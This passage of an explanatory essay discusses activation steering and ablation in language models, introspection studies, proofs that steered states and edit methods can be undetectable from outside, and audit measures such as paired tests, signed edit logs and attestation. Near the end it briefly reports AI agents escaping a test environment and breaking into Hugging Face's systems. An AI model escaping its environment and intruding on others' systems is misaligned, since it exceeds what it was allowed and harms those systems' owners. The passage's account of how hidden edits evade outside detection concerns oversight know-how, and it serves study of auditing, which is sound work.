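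Noticing the edit didn't help the models resist it. The researchers steered five models towards wrong answers, and all five gave the intended wrong answer more often after the training. The rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% in Gemma 2 9B. This was partly because strong steering made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and stated the wrong answer clearly. A model that notices an edit may therefore still give version A unless someone also trains it to add a notice.

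*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests whether models can detect injected concepts without being trained to do so. The researchers told Gemma 3 27B that they might inject a thought, added a vector for a concept such as "bread", and asked whether it detected one. At one injection strength, the model detected the concept 10.8% of the time, with no false alarms. When the researchers ablated the model's refusal direction, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. Training a single added vector raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. The model's ability to detect injections seems to be partly suppressed, perhaps because models learn to deny having thoughts.

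A user who suspects nothing is unlikely to ask about injected thoughts. When the researchers didn't mention injection and asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, it detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms.

Both studies add a concept, while the medicine edit removes one. In the toy model, ablation leaves the activation at 0 along the drug-interaction direction. That value is also normal in a recipe or a poem, so it is unusual only in an answer about this medicine, where the unedited model would have 2. To notice the removal, a model would have to compare its activation with the one the question should have produced. The editor can make an added vector conspicuous by choosing a large α, but ablation can remove only as much of a concept as the activation contains.

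Neither study tests removal directly, but *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* comes closest with an experiment on pairs of concepts. The researchers subtracted one concept's vector from the other's and injected the difference, then reversed the subtraction and injected that. The model detected both injections for 23.3% of the pairs made from easily detected concepts. But each injection added one concept while subtracting the other. A direct test would ablate "bread" during a conversation about a bakery and ask the model whether anything was missing, with control runs that ablated a random direction or nothing.

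### Activations that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost always puts a model into an internal state that no prompt could produce. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. At a given layer, each prompt produces one activation, which is a point in a continuous space. Steering adds a vector to that activation, and the chance that the result exactly matches another prompt's activation is zero.

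Editors don't choose vectors at random, but the proof also covers vectors made by subtracting one average from another. It applies whether the editor adds the vector to the activations or subtracts it. Even if an editor built a vector to force a match at one token, the activations would almost surely differ at the next token.

Mishra and colleagues also tried to work backwards from activations to prompts in three models with up to about a billion parameters. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until one reproduces the activation. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but failed at the first token for every steered activation. When they took the nearest token instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and that prompt produced the unsteered answer.

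The theorem rules out only exact matches, and some prompt might come close enough to have the same effect. The theorem also assumes that the editor adds a fixed vector, whereas ablation removes a different amount from each activation.

The result means that outsiders can't study a steered model just by prompting an unsteered one. Telling Fable to give weaker help with chip design, for example, might not show what the hidden safeguard did to its answers. But the answers themselves don't have to look different. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) proved that changed weights and an adjustment made while the model runs can produce exactly the same probabilities for every possible answer. In the toy model, ablation cuts the chance of the warning from 62% to 18%. Subtracting 2 from the warning's score after the last layer has exactly the same effect, and retraining could too. When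 the probabilities match, outsiders can't tell which method the editor used, however many questions they ask the model.

An auditor with the unedited weights and a record of the activations can do much better by running the same text through the unedited model and comparing the activations. In the toy model, the rerun gives (2, 1), while the recorded activations are (0.8, −0.6). The difference is (1.2, 1.6), which is exactly twice the vector v = (0.6, 0.8), so the auditor can tell that the model was edited and which direction was removed. In a real model, rounding would add small differences, and the auditor would need the full input, including any hidden prompt. She would also have to trust that the company had given her the real activations.

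### What an auditor would need

Companies resist giving outsiders this much access, partly to protect trade secrets and users' privacy. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much difference access makes. They varied how much of a model an auditor could see, how many queries she could make and how large a probe she could train.

Access to the hidden layer nearest the output was crucial for detecting lies in four large language models. More data and computing power helped modestly. Deeper access did not always improve detection of types of lie the probe had not been trained on.

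Another of their tests is more relevant to a company with something to hide. The auditor had to determine whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive, and the early layers helped most. However, this test used small classifiers rather than language models.

An auditor who suspects a silent omission may benefit most from access to a switch that turns the edit on and off, so that she can run a paired test. She wouldn't need a probe or to see the vector, so the company might worry less about trade secrets. But she would need to know that the edit exists and which questions trigger it, and the switch would have to control the system that real users receive.

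Outside investigators have recently had far less than this. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only outside investigation. It covered seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

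A signed log of edits would require less access. Each time an editor changed the running system, the company would record the date, the model version, and the edit's layer, strength, purpose and triggering condition. It could keep the vector private and record only a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any number in the vector changes. An auditor could later ask for the vector and check it against the hash. A digital signature and a copy held by an outside body would make the log hard to rewrite.

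A signature can't show that the log is complete, since a company could leave an edit out. Camargo discusses attestation, a technique that would help, in which secure hardware certifies what software is running on it. If the attested software could apply only logged edits, an unlogged edit would require different software, and the attestation would no longer match. The log still wouldn't show how an edit changes the answers, so auditors would also need to run the comparison with the switch.

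The log could also help individual users if the company recorded which edits acted on each answer. The engineer who asked Fable on 9 June about a stalled training run could then have found out whether the safeguard had affected the reply.
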